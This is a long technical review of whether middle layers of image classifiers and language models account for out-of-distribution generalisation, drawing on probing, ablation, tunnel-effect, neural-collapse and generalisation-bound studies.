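# Intermediate layers and out-of-distribution generalisation in large language models

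## The claim and what would establish it

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a trained model to answer correctly when its inputs differ systematically from its training data. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, pass text through a stack of similar layers, with a dozen in a small model and 96 in GPT-3. Some researchers hold that the middle layers are responsible for this ability, and that the last layers add little to it or even harm it. The idea has a precedent in image recognition, where Uselis and Oh (2025) found in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* that earlier layers often gave better features for unfamiliar pictures than the last layer did. Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) proposed in *The Generalization Ridge* that a language model's most generalisable representation is at one intermediate layer, and that later layers increasingly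 specialise in memorised training patterns.

Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what "responsible" and "unfamiliar" mean, and both words are hard to define without some idea of how these models work.

### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present everything that follows as a series of additions. Each layer (or block) has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that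 for layer l

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the hidden state, the model's vector for one token after layer l. The attention update aₗ depends on the hidden states that enter the layer, and the feedforward update mₗ depends on hₗ₋₁ + aₗ. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

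The running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a channel between layers, in which whatever one layer adds persists unless a later layer deletes it. Any claim about where something happens has to account for this, because the hidden state after layer 16 contains the updates of sixteen layers, and information found there may have entered at layer 3.

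Studies give depth either as a layer number or as a percentage. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, number layers from zero, so 60% depth in a 32-layer model means layer 18, the nineteenth block. There is no agreed range for "intermediate" layers. Chang and colleagues use the term for layers 10 and 11 of a twelve-layer model, which another reader might well call late.

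Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust all the model's weights so that it predicts the next token in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, they or others continue training it on a narrower set of text, such as puzzles about family relations. A frozen model is one whose weights the researcher leaves unchanged.

### What "out of distribution" refers to

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if their source differs in some stated way. Uselis and Oh write the OOD condition as P_ID(X, Y) ≠ P_OOD(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the correct answer. The inequality covers cases where the inputs look new but the rule linking them to answers stays the same, and cases where the rule changes.

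In one common shift, the rule stays the same but the words change. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses patterns such as ABBA, which appears as "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in another. The vocabularies share no words, so a classifier that learns the pattern from the first and recognises it in the second cannot be relying on particular words.

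Other experiments change a parameter of the rule. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned models on number sequences that rise by a fixed step and wrap round at 13, much as hours wrap round at 12, and then tested them on sequences that wrap round at other numbers from 5 to 25. The sequence 3, 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, 0, 2, 4 continues with 1 if the numbers wrap round at 5; a model fixed on 13 would add the step of 2 and answer 6. (Where the last step does not wrap, the addition comes out the same under both rules, so only some of the test items really require the new parameter.)

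A change of domain or language is a less controlled test. Someone might train a classifier on English film reviews and test it on reviews of kitchen equipment, or on German reviews. Vocabulary, style and subject all change at once, so it is hard to attribute a fall in accuracy to any one of them.

In a reversed spurious correlation, a feature accompanies the right answer throughout training without being the reason for it, and the test reverses that association. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models whose training sequences tied particular tokens to particular roles in a rule. When the test swapped the roles, models with a 100-token vocabulary and complete bias in training failed, while models with larger vocabularies succeeded at every level of bias. This kind of test is harsher than the others because a model that relies on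 the old association will favour the wrong answer rather than guess.

Tests with deeper structures use familiar elements but combine more of them than the training examples did. Training might contain two-step relations ("her mother's brother") and the test five-step ones. This shift makes results about layers hard to interpret, because a longer chain may need more layers to process regardless of where the general rule is located.

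All five examples rely on knowing what the training data were. We usually don't know this for a pretrained language model because, as *LUNA* (2023) notes, the data are often inaccessible or too large to explore. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that test items may have appeared in pretraining, in which case a fall in accuracy reflects the distance from the pretraining and later training data combined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises the possibility that a model looks robust only because a benchmark resembles its pretraining text.

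There are ways round this, but all have drawbacks. Researchers can collect texts that appeared after the model's training ended, though new texts may closely resemble old ones. They can also train a model from scratch. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with TinyStories, a corpus of machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, and then adds errors to the test texts. This creates a clear difference between training and test data, but only for a toy model. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, combine training on a synthetic example with tests of pretrained models, which have to infer a hidden rule from the prompt without fine-tuning.

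Most studies of layers take the easier option of defining OOD relative to the data used to fine-tune the model or to fit a classifier on its hidden states. This is sensible, but it limits what the results mean. If a classifier fitted to hidden states from English text also works on those from German text, it has generalised to a language that is new to the classifier, but the language model may have been trained on millions of German pages. OOD generalisation also differs from OOD detection, which only requires a system to flag unfamiliar inputs. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for detection, a single intermediate layer of a vision model rarely improves on the last layer.

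### Probes, early exit and ablation

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states. Researchers run a frozen model on labelled examples, save the hidden state h after one layer, and fit weights W and b so that Wh + b predicts the label. Accuracy on new examples measures how well a linear rule can recover the label at that layer. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Odonnat and colleagues, for example, trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on blurred or noisy ones.

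Uselis and Oh fitted probes to OOD examples and, separately, to ID examples only, and the choice matters. A probe fitted to OOD examples shows whether the information is present in the hidden states at all. Fitting the probe only to ID examples is a stricter test, because the same W and b must still work after the shift.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives a case in which a probe's R², the share of variation it explains, fell from 0.64 to 0.40 under a shift. Either the hidden states had become worse, or the shifted data contained less information about the target to begin with. Comparing layers on the same shifted data helps separate these explanations, because the shifted data impose the same limit on every layer.

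In early exit, the researcher applies the model's own unembedding matrix to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing, so no new classifier is needed. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the basic version, called the logit lens, and a refinement called the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction to the hidden state first. The correction is meant to address problems like the one in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which shows two small models where the logit lens gives a very high probability to the input token at many layers, when one would expect it to predict the next token. A poor early-exit score can therefore mean either that the information is missing or that it is present in a form the output matrix cannot yet use.

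Ablation intervenes in the computation. To ablate layer l, the researcher sets aₗ + mₗ to zero, so that hₗ = hₗ₋₁, then runs the model again and records how much accuracy it loses. The same operation works on a single attention head, one of the parallel units in the attention part. Ferrando and colleagues list milder variants, which replace an update with its average over other inputs or with its value on one other input. Zeroing can give later layers values outside their normal range, so the loss may come partly from these unusual values rather than from the missing update. Later components also sometimes compensate for the missing one, and the measured loss then understates what it did.

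### Three meanings of "responsible"

The weakest reading of the claim is that the information needed for out-of-distribution (OOD) answers can be read from the middle layers. Probes and early exits can establish this, and there is already plenty of evidence that middle layers hold useful information in general. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that intermediate layers of language models beat the last layer by up to 16% on a set of 32 tasks. But the model may not use the information that a probe can read, because a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never uses (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Such leftovers are likely because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there by default.

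A stronger reading is that the model's output depends on those layers, meaning that the model answers worse without them. Establishing this requires an intervention such as ablation. Neither readability nor dependence implies the other. The early layers that assemble pieces of words into words are a plausible example of dependence without readability. A probe for family relations would find little there, yet a model that lost those layers could hardly solve a puzzle about families.

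The remaining reading is that training puts whatever generalises in the middle layers. This is a claim about the weights and how training set them, so ablating the finished model cannot settle it. Suppose that pretraining gave the middle layers a good representation of family relations, and that fine-tuning then changed only the late layers, which now use that representation to solve puzzles. The output depends on the middle layers, but what the model learned from fine-tuning is in the late layers. A more direct test is to train only some of the layers and check whether the new behaviour carries over to OOD inputs. Even a clear success would show only that training can put the behaviour in those layers, because ordinary training can change every layer and may put it somewhere else.

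### General and specific importance

Under any of these readings, a layer may matter for unfamiliar inputs simply because it matters for all inputs. The claim about OOD generalisation is interesting only if the middle layers matter more for OOD inputs than for ID ones. For ablation, the quantity that bears on this is

contrast = (OOD accuracy lost) − (ID accuracy lost)

Take an invented model that answers 90% of ID questions and 60% of OOD questions correctly, and remove one of two blocks.

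| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | ID loss | OOD loss | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90 | 60 | – | – | – |
| Without block A | 70 | 38 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Without block B | 88 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 18 |

Removing block B barely affects the model's performance on familiar questions but loses a third of its correct answers on unfamiliar ones. This is the pattern needed to claim that a block is specifically responsible for generalisation. Removing block A does slightly more damage on unfamiliar questions, but it also hurts performance on familiar ones. The OOD column alone therefore can't show which block is specifically responsible.

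With 500 questions in each test set, the contrast for block A has a standard error of at least 2.5 points, so its value of 2 is indistinguishable from zero. But the model without block A loses 22% of its original ID accuracy and 37% of its original OOD accuracy, so block A also looks somewhat specific when the losses are measured proportionally. OOD questions are also usually harder, and any damage to a model may reduce accuracy on hard questions first. A good control would be a set of ID questions on which the intact model also scores about 60%. Since the claim is about the middle of the network, the contrast also has to be larger there than at the early and late layers.

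The same subtraction works for probes, using a middle layer's advantage over the last layer on OOD data minus its advantage on ID data. Odonnat and colleagues report something close to this for vision models. As they corrupted the test images more severely, the best probing location gained a larger advantage over the final layer, and the best depth moved towards earlier layers. They chose the best location by its test accuracy, which inflates its measured advantage, but the trend with severity is the right kind of evidence for a claim about readability.

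Restricted-training experiments should compare a model in which only the middle layers could change with one in which only the late layers could. If both score 90% on ID questions, but the middle-layer model scores 70% on OOD questions and the late-layer model 50%, then where the learning took place affected generalisation. If the late-layer model also scores only 70% on ID questions, it may just have learned the task less thoroughly.

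## Probes on image classifiers trained for one task

The idea that late layers generalise worse than middle ones comes from work on image classifiers, mostly done between 2014 and 2025. These networks learn a single task, such as telling ten kinds of object apart, from labelled pictures. Most are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image to detect patterns and combine these into larger patterns from layer to layer. They are far smaller than current language models. They also learn from a much narrower range of data, and this difference matters a good deal.

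### Copying layers from one network to another

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how useful each layer's features are for a task other than the one the network learned. They randomly divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, about 1.3 million labelled photographs, into halves A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first n layers of network A, froze them, added untrained layers on top and trained only those on B. If the copied layers held general features, the hybrid would do as well as network B, which classified 62.5% of its test images correctly.

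With one or two copied layers, the network did almost exactly as well. Accuracy fell slightly with three and further with four to seven. Specialisation caused only part of this loss. In a control, layers were copied from network B and the rest were retrained on B, and accuracy still fell, most of all when the network was cut at layer 4 or 5. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and retraining only the upper layers could not recover the fit. This adaptation accounts for most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while features specific to the original classes account for most of it at layers 6 and 7. When A held only man-made objects and B only natural ones, the loss at the deepest copied layer was 25%, compared with 8% for the random halves.

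On this evidence, the earliest layers are the most general, and there is no peak in the middle. Whether a peak appears depends on the test. Yosinski and colleagues trained several new layers above the copied ones, and these could do whatever processing was still missing. A linear probe can't do this extra processing, so it scores badly on early layers, where the features are general but too simple to separate the classes. If features become both more useful and more specialised with depth, a probe's accuracy on a new task should rise and then fall.

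### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) reported this rise and fall in *The Tunnel Effect*. They used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), VGG-19 and ResNet-34. The MLP has no image filters, and VGG-19 is a plain stack of 19 layers. ResNet-34 has 34 layers, with skip connections that add a block's input to its output, much as a transformer does. They trained the networks mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, then fitted a linear probe to each layer.

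Probe accuracy rose over the first part of each network and then levelled off. The layers where accuracy rises are called the extractor, and the remaining layers are called the tunnel. The tunnel begins at the layer where a probe first reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. For a network that scores 94%, that is the layer where a probe first scores about 89%.

| Network | Layers | Tunnel starts, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
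|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 13 | 4 (31% depth) | – | – |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 (36%) | 8 (42%) | 7 (36%) |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 (58%) | 29 (85%) | 17 (50%) |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and CINIC-10 adds downsized ImageNet images to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The layer numbers are approximate. Other counts in the same paper differ by a layer or two, and a 98% threshold moves the start of the CIFAR-10 ResNet's tunnel from layer 20 to layer 29.

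The features become less varied inside the tunnel. Masarczyk and colleagues measured this with the numerical rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. They calculated it by counting the singular values of the features' covariance matrix that were above a thousandth of the largest. In the MLP and VGG-19, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes. The features of pictures in the same class moved closer together and the classes moved further apart, which resembles neural collapse, where each class shrinks towards a single point. ResNet-34 kept a higher rank, with a jump at layer 29.

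For the OOD test, they froze the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted new probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, the best layer was the last one before the tunnel. From there accuracy fell, roughly in step with the rank, while probes for the original ten classes lost no accuracy over the same layers. This difference supports a claim specifically about OOD data, at least for linear readability. Since the new probes were trained on OOD examples, the later layers must have lost linearly readable information about those classes.

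This is a severe test, however, because every class was new. A network trained only to tell cats from lorries gains nothing by keeping features that distinguish one flower from another. Masarczyk and colleagues also tested a milder shift with STL-10, which takes its pictures from ImageNet but shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Of all the OOD sets they tried, STL-10 showed the least deterioration in the tunnel.

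Training on fewer classes made the tunnel longer. With three or five of the ten CINIC-10 classes, ResNet-34's tunnel began at layer 9 instead of layer 17. The change was much smaller in VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, where the tunnel began at layer 7 with all ten classes and layer 6 with three, a difference within the imprecision of the layer counts. In networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-100 and probed on CIFAR-10, OOD accuracy also fell earlier when the training set had fewer classes. The number of training images seemed not to matter, since VGG-19's tunnel began at the same layer for CIFAR-10 and for CINIC-10, which is several times larger. In MLPs of different depths, the extractor always ended at about the same layer, so additional layers only lengthened the tunnel.

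A flat probe curve is very weak evidence about whether the model uses a layer. The tunnel's weights change much less during training than the extractor's, but when Masarczyk and colleagues reset them to their values before training, the network lost significant accuracy, though they give no figure. The final classifier had been trained on the output of the trained tunnel, and resetting the weights changed that output. They also trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch, and these did about as well as the full network as long as they had at least as many layers as its extractor. The task can therefore be solved without a tunnel, even though a network that has formed one during training depends on it.

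Skip connections may weaken the tunnel effect. Without them, the ResNets reached their plateau two layers earlier and lost more OOD accuracy in the tunnel. Transformers have skip connections throughout, so the results from the plain MLP and VGG-19, which have the longest tunnels, are probably the least applicable to language models.

### When the tunnel shrinks or disappears

All of these networks were trained on tiny images, and most were trained on only ten classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect holds under other conditions. They trained 64 networks, 52 of them on ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes), eight on CIFAR-100 and four on CIFAR-10. The networks covered eight architectures, including vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them roughly as a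 language model processes tokens. They tested each network on eight OOD data sets, including sets of bird species, aircraft and flowers, and used 8,604 linear probes in total.

They also changed the measure. The 95% criterion depends only on ID accuracy, and it can miss the point where OOD accuracy begins to fall. In one 17-layer VGG variant, ID probes reached 95% of their final accuracy at layer 14, but OOD accuracy had been falling since layer 9. Harun and colleagues therefore computed the share of OOD performance retained,

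r = 100 × aₚ / aₘ

where aₘ is the OOD accuracy at the best layer and aₚ the accuracy at the penultimate layer, the one just before the final classifier. If the best layer scores 50% and the penultimate layer 40%, r is 80. It can't go above 100, since the best layer is by definition at least as good as the penultimate one, and chance differences between layers will push it a little below 100 even where there is no tunnel.

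Four paired comparisons give an idea of the size of the effects:

| Condition with the stronger tunnel | r | Condition with the weaker tunnel | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data augmentation | 64.3 | Random crops and mirror images in training | 78.4 |
| 17-layer VGG | 69.4 | 11-layer VGG | 89.2 |
| VGG that shrinks the image from the first stage | 64.9 | VGG that keeps full resolution for two stages | 84.4 |
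| ResNet-18, first filter 7 × 7 | 66.7 | 17-layer VGG, first filter 3 × 3 | 76.7 |

The last pair differs in more than the filter, so it is weak evidence about filters. The comparison for surplus capacity, the cause Masarczyk and colleagues emphasised, has a similar problem. An 11-layer VGG retained 87.2% and a ResNet-34 retained 62.8%. The ResNet has more than twice as many parameters per training image, but it is also much deeper. When Harun and colleagues fitted a regression to all the variables together, surplus capacity played only a minor part.

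In that regression, the number of training classes had the largest effect on r, followed by augmentation. One experiment separated the number of classes from the amount of data by keeping the training set at 10,000 pictures and dividing it among 10, 50 or 100 classes. More classes greatly reduced the tunnel, whereas more pictures per class, with the number of classes fixed, made relatively little difference. Higher image resolution also helped, but its effect on r was small, and undetectable between 32 and 64 pixels. The choice between a convolutional network and a vision transformer mattered least.

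Averaged over the OOD data sets, 39 of the 64 networks had strong tunnels (r below 80), 13 had medium ones, eight had weak ones and four had practically none (r of 95 or more). These results contradict the claim that sufficiently large networks always form a tunnel that harms generalisation. They do not show how common tunnels are in practice, because the design deliberately included unfavourable conditions, such as training half the networks without augmentation. Eight widely used networks trained on the full 1,000 ImageNet classes are a better guide to practice. Six of these had no tunnel, and the other two, both versions of ResNet-50, had weak ones.

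Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and, with enough diversity, takes up the whole network.

They also disagree with the earlier work about what the tunnel learns. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the tunnel after each task. Putting the second tunnel on the first extractor left accuracy on the first task almost unchanged (92.5% against 92.0%), so the tunnel seemed to compress features in the same way whatever the classes were. With ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, the same swap cut accuracy from 64.0% to 37.6% on small images and from 74.4% to 54.3% on large ones, which showed that the late layers had learned something specific to their task in this richer setting.

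Neither group tested language models. If the revised hypothesis applies to them, a pretrained model should have little or no tunnel, because its training text covers almost every subject and it chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Fine-tuning on a narrow task with only a few possible answers seems more like training on CIFAR-10, so a tunnel would be less surprising there.

### Retraining the last layer

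Most of the tests so far used new classes. In another common kind of shift, the classes stay the same but a misleading association in the training data no longer holds. Waterbirds, a standard data set for this, contains pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the bird. A network can do well on average by using the background, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background on which the network does worst. CelebA, a data set of celebrity faces, poses a similar problem because the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men are rare. MultiCelebA has more than one misleading attribute.

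In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed freezing the whole network except its final linear classifier, and retraining that classifier on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group. Surgical fine-tuning instead retrains a chosen block inside the network. In a comparison by Uselis and Oh, last-layer retraining raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary networks from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.6% on CelebA.

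This result is hard to reconcile with the view that late layers discard the features that generalise. The network's final features must still have included those of the bird, and the original classifier had given too much weight to the background. The result is easier to reconcile with the tunnel effect if compression mainly removes features that don't help predict the training labels. The bird's shape helps predict the label, so it survives, as does the background. Distinguishing classes that the network never saw may require features that didn't help predict any of its training labels. The mild result on STL-10 also fits this account.

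### Intermediate layer classifiers

Uselis and Oh asked whether an earlier layer would do even better. Their intermediate layer classifier is a linear probe that makes the final prediction from layer l, so the later layers are not used. In the few-shot design, the probe learns from labelled OOD images, as in last-layer retraining. In the zero-shot design, it learns only from the data that trained the network, including any misleading associations in that data.

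| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Zero-shot, last layer | Zero-shot, best earlier layer | Few-shot, last layer | Few-shot, best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 |

(The few-shot columns are for probes that learned from all the available OOD data.)

The zero-shot gains are large, but the term "zero-shot" is too strong, because Uselis and Oh chose the layer, learning rate and regularisation by accuracy on labelled OOD images. Without such images, one would not know which layer to use, and the best layer varies between data sets. The earlier-layer method also had seven layers to choose from, while the method it was compared with had one. This biases the comparison slightly in its favour, although choosing among seven layers could hardly produce a 26-point gain on CelebA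 by chance.

When the probe is trained on OOD images, most of the earlier layers' advantage disappears. On Waterbirds it is 0.1 points, and a direct comparison of the last two layers gives the same difference (94.0% against 93.9%). So the last layer of the Waterbirds network contained nearly all the information that the earlier layers did, but probes trained on biased data picked up different features from it. On MultiCelebA an advantage of about three points remains, so some information was probably lost there, or at least became harder to read linearly. Probes on earlier layers also need fewer OOD examples. With 3% of the OOD data or less, they were ahead by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27 on MultiCelebA.

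The word "intermediate" can also mislead here. Uselis and Oh count eight layers in a ResNet, and they found that layer 7 beat layer 8, the penultimate layer of the network, on every data set in their main comparison by depth. However, the last part they list is average pooling, which replaces each feature's values across the picture with their mean and has no trained weights. Layer 7 therefore appears to hold the same features as layer 8, but before the averaging. On Waterbirds the zero-shot probe scored 86.7% at layer 7 and 79.4% at layer 8, so nearly all of the gain comes from skipping the averaging. This is only weak evidence about whether the trained late layers are too specialised.

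The CelebA result is harder to explain away because the zero-shot probe reached 80.6% at layer 5, which has two more trained stages above it. A control on CIFAR-10C, a version of CIFAR-10 with corruptions such as noise and blur, helps to separate the two effects. Earlier layers have more features, which might favour them, so Uselis and Oh reduced every layer of a ResNet-18 to 512 dimensions and fitted probes to corrupted images. Accuracy was 74.6% at layer 6, 71.3% at layer 7 and 69.9% at layer 8. About two-thirds of the fall happens between layers 6 and 7, where there are trained weights.

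The advantage of earlier layers is specific to OOD data. ID accuracy generally rose with depth and was at or near its highest at the penultimate layer, even where OOD accuracy peaked earlier.

Vision transformers, the closest relatives of language models in this work, gained much less than ResNets from probing earlier layers. With plentiful OOD data for the probe, a ResNet's best earlier layer beat its last by 16.8 points on coloured digits whose colour was misleading in training, by 6.3 on CIFAR-10C and by 1.6 on CIFAR-100C. For vision transformers, the differences were 1.1, 1.3 and −0.2 points. In the zero-shot design, a transformer gained about one point on CIFAR-100C, compared with three for a ResNet-18. Uselis and Oh did not test transformers on Waterbirds or the face data, where ResNets had their largest zero-shot gains, so this study does not show whether transformers would gain similarly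 there.

To find out why earlier layers do better, they compared how far test pictures lie from training pictures at each layer. For a group g, such as blond men, the sensitivity score at layer l is

sensₗ = | 1 − distₗ(train, test) / distₗ(train, train) |

where distₗ is the average squared distance between the layer's features for two pictures from that group. If two training pictures are 10 apart on average, and a training and a test picture 13 apart, the score is 0.3. A score of zero means that test pictures are no further from the training pictures than these are from each other. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, rare groups had clearly higher scores at the penultimate layer than at earlier ones, while common groups changed less with depth.

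Uselis and Oh take this to mean that earlier layers are more stable under the shift, which would explain why a probe fitted to ID data carries over. But the score is a ratio, and it also rises if the training pictures move closer together while the test pictures stay where they are. That could happen if the network had memorised its few training pictures of blond men, a possibility they mention when discussing the last layer's weak results. The late layers would then be overfitted to particular examples rather than sensitive to new conditions, and would need a different remedy.

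## Theories of why later layers could generalise worse

Probes can show that late layers lose readable information about unfamiliar inputs, but not why training would produce such layers. The proposed explanations rely on neural collapse, on a mathematical bound that singles out one layer, and on information theory. Most of this work is about classifiers with a few balanced labels, and predicting the next token is a rather different task.

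### Neural collapse

Masarczyk and colleagues compared the shrinking features in their tunnel to neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho had found in the last layer of image classifiers (*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, 2020). Papyan and colleagues kept training networks that no longer made errors on the training images. The features of each class moved towards the class mean, the means became equally spaced, and the classifier ended up choosing the nearest mean. This happened in three architectures on seven data sets.

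A simple measure of collapse, from *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021), is the ratio of within-class to between-class variance. For two classes it is

V = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average squared distances of each class's features from its mean.

Suppose a network learns to tell animals from vehicles, and one of its middle layers computes two features for each picture. The first separates animals from vehicles, and the second separates cats from dogs and cars from lorries.

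| | Middle layer | Late layer, partly collapsed | Late layer, fully collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (1, −1) | (1, −0.1) | (1, 0) |
| Car | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0.1) | (−1, 0) |
| Lorry | (−1, −1) | (−1, −0.1) | (−1, 0) |
| V | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0 |

All three versions separate animals from vehicles perfectly. But after full collapse, a cat and a dog have the same vector, so no classifier that uses this layer can tell them apart, however many labelled cats and dogs it is trained on. After partial collapse, a probe can still separate them by giving the second feature ten times the weight. This is harder if the probe is penalised for large weights, or if the features also vary randomly by about 0.1. Real networks collapse only partially, so whether a distinction is lost depends partly on the probe.

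The original measure can be misleading here. Papyan and colleagues calculated Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Σ_W is the within-class covariance, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, † denotes the pseudoinverse and C is the number of classes. This measure includes only the within-class variation along directions that separate the class means. In the example, it is already zero at the middle layer, where cats and dogs are still easy to tell apart.

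Collapse must also increase with depth for later layers to be at a disadvantage. Odonnat and colleagues cite earlier work that found weaker collapse in intermediate layers than in later ones. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the best possible solutions for such networks are approximately collapsed, and that they get closer to full collapse as networks get deeper. But ordinary training may not reach these solutions, and the theorem compares networks of different depths, not layers within one network.

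Collapse does not necessarily harm generalisation. The networks of Papyan and colleagues gained a median of 0.35 points of test accuracy between the point where training errors vanished and the end of training, although two of the three ImageNet networks lost accuracy. However, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings where more collapse on the training data was associated with worse results, both on test data from the same source and on new tasks.

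There is also a theoretical argument that collapse helps with new tasks. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) explains that a network that has collapsed on enough training classes, with enough examples of each, should make few errors on new classes after seeing only a few examples of them. The argument assumes that the old and new classes are drawn at random from the same population. Under this assumption, a network that has learned to group hundreds of kinds of object will probably group another kind as well. Separating cats from dogs violates the assumption if training treated them as one class. The argument agrees with Harun and colleagues' finding that the number of training classes had the largest effect on how well the last layers preserved OOD accuracy.

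### The funnel-layer bound

Another argument concerns the generalisation gap, which is a network's average loss on new examples minus its average loss on the training examples. He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, proved an upper limit on the expected gap for a feedforward network with L layers and n training examples:

gap ≤ min over l of (ρ₀/n) Σᵢ E[ Aₗ · W₁(Pₗ,ᵢ , Pₗ) ]

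Aₗ = max(1, the product of ρⱼ‖Wⱼ‖ over all layers j above l)

Here Pₗ,ᵢ is the joint distribution of training example i's layer-l features and label, given the trained weights, and Pₗ is the same distribution for a new example. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. The constant ρ₀ limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction, ρⱼ limits how fast layer j's activation function changes with its input, and ‖Wⱼ‖ is the most that layer j's weights can stretch a vector. Aₗ therefore limits how much the layers above l can magnify a difference between training and test features.

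The gap is small if training and test features are close together at some layer and later layers can't magnify the difference much. He and colleagues call the layer with the smallest term the generalisation funnel layer. Chang and colleagues cite this result as their reason for looking for the most generalisable representation in the middle layers of language models.

The example of a funnel in the middle is a ten-layer linear network with a tanh function at its output. Its weights were set by a formula rather than by ordinary training, so that the first three, five or seven layers strongly shrank the input. The reported funnel was at layer 3, 5 or 7 accordingly. However, the calculation drops Aₗ on the assumption that the later layers do not amplify. They must, because the scale at the output is five times the scale at the chosen layer. With Aₗ restored, the last layer has the smallest term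 in all three cases.

The same is true of every network the theorem covers. The layers above l can stretch the distance between two distributions by at most Aₗ, so

W₁ at layer L ≤ Aₗ × (W₁ at layer l)

The left side is the last layer's term in the bound and the right side is layer l's, apart from the averaging and constants they share. An earlier layer's term can equal the last layer's but never be smaller. Without Aₗ, the distance can be smallest at a middle layer, but this can happen merely because the network's features are smaller there.

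He and colleagues also proved a bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. This bound never loosens with depth, so it too is tightest at the last layer.

Even a real funnel in the middle would not by itself predict OOD behaviour, because the theorem applies when training and test examples come from the same distribution. An OOD version would have to compare training features with features from the shifted distribution, and the distance between them might be smallest at a different layer. A small gap between training and test performance also does not guarantee accuracy. A classifier that gives the same answer to every question has almost no gap but does badly on both sets.

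### Information and depth

The data-processing inequality says that processing a signal cannot add information about anything else. Let X be the input text, Y the correct answer and Hₗ the hidden states of all tokens after layer l. A transformer computes Hₗ₊₁ from Hₗ alone, so

I(Hₗ₊₁ ; Y) ≤ I(Hₗ ; Y) ≤ I(X ; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Taken together, then, the hidden states can only keep or lose information about the answer as depth increases.

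A single token's state can gain information from other tokens through attention. In "The capital of France is", the state for "is" starts with no information about France, and attention has to add it before the model can use that state to predict "Paris". If a layer's attention adds nothing from other tokens, the token's new state depends only on its own previous state, so the inequality applies to that token on its own. *ShishuLM* (2025) cites work by Artzy and Schwartz in which early layers used attention mainly to gather information from previous tokens, while later layers mostly consolidated it. If so, the information in one token's state would rise in the early layers, then level off or fall.

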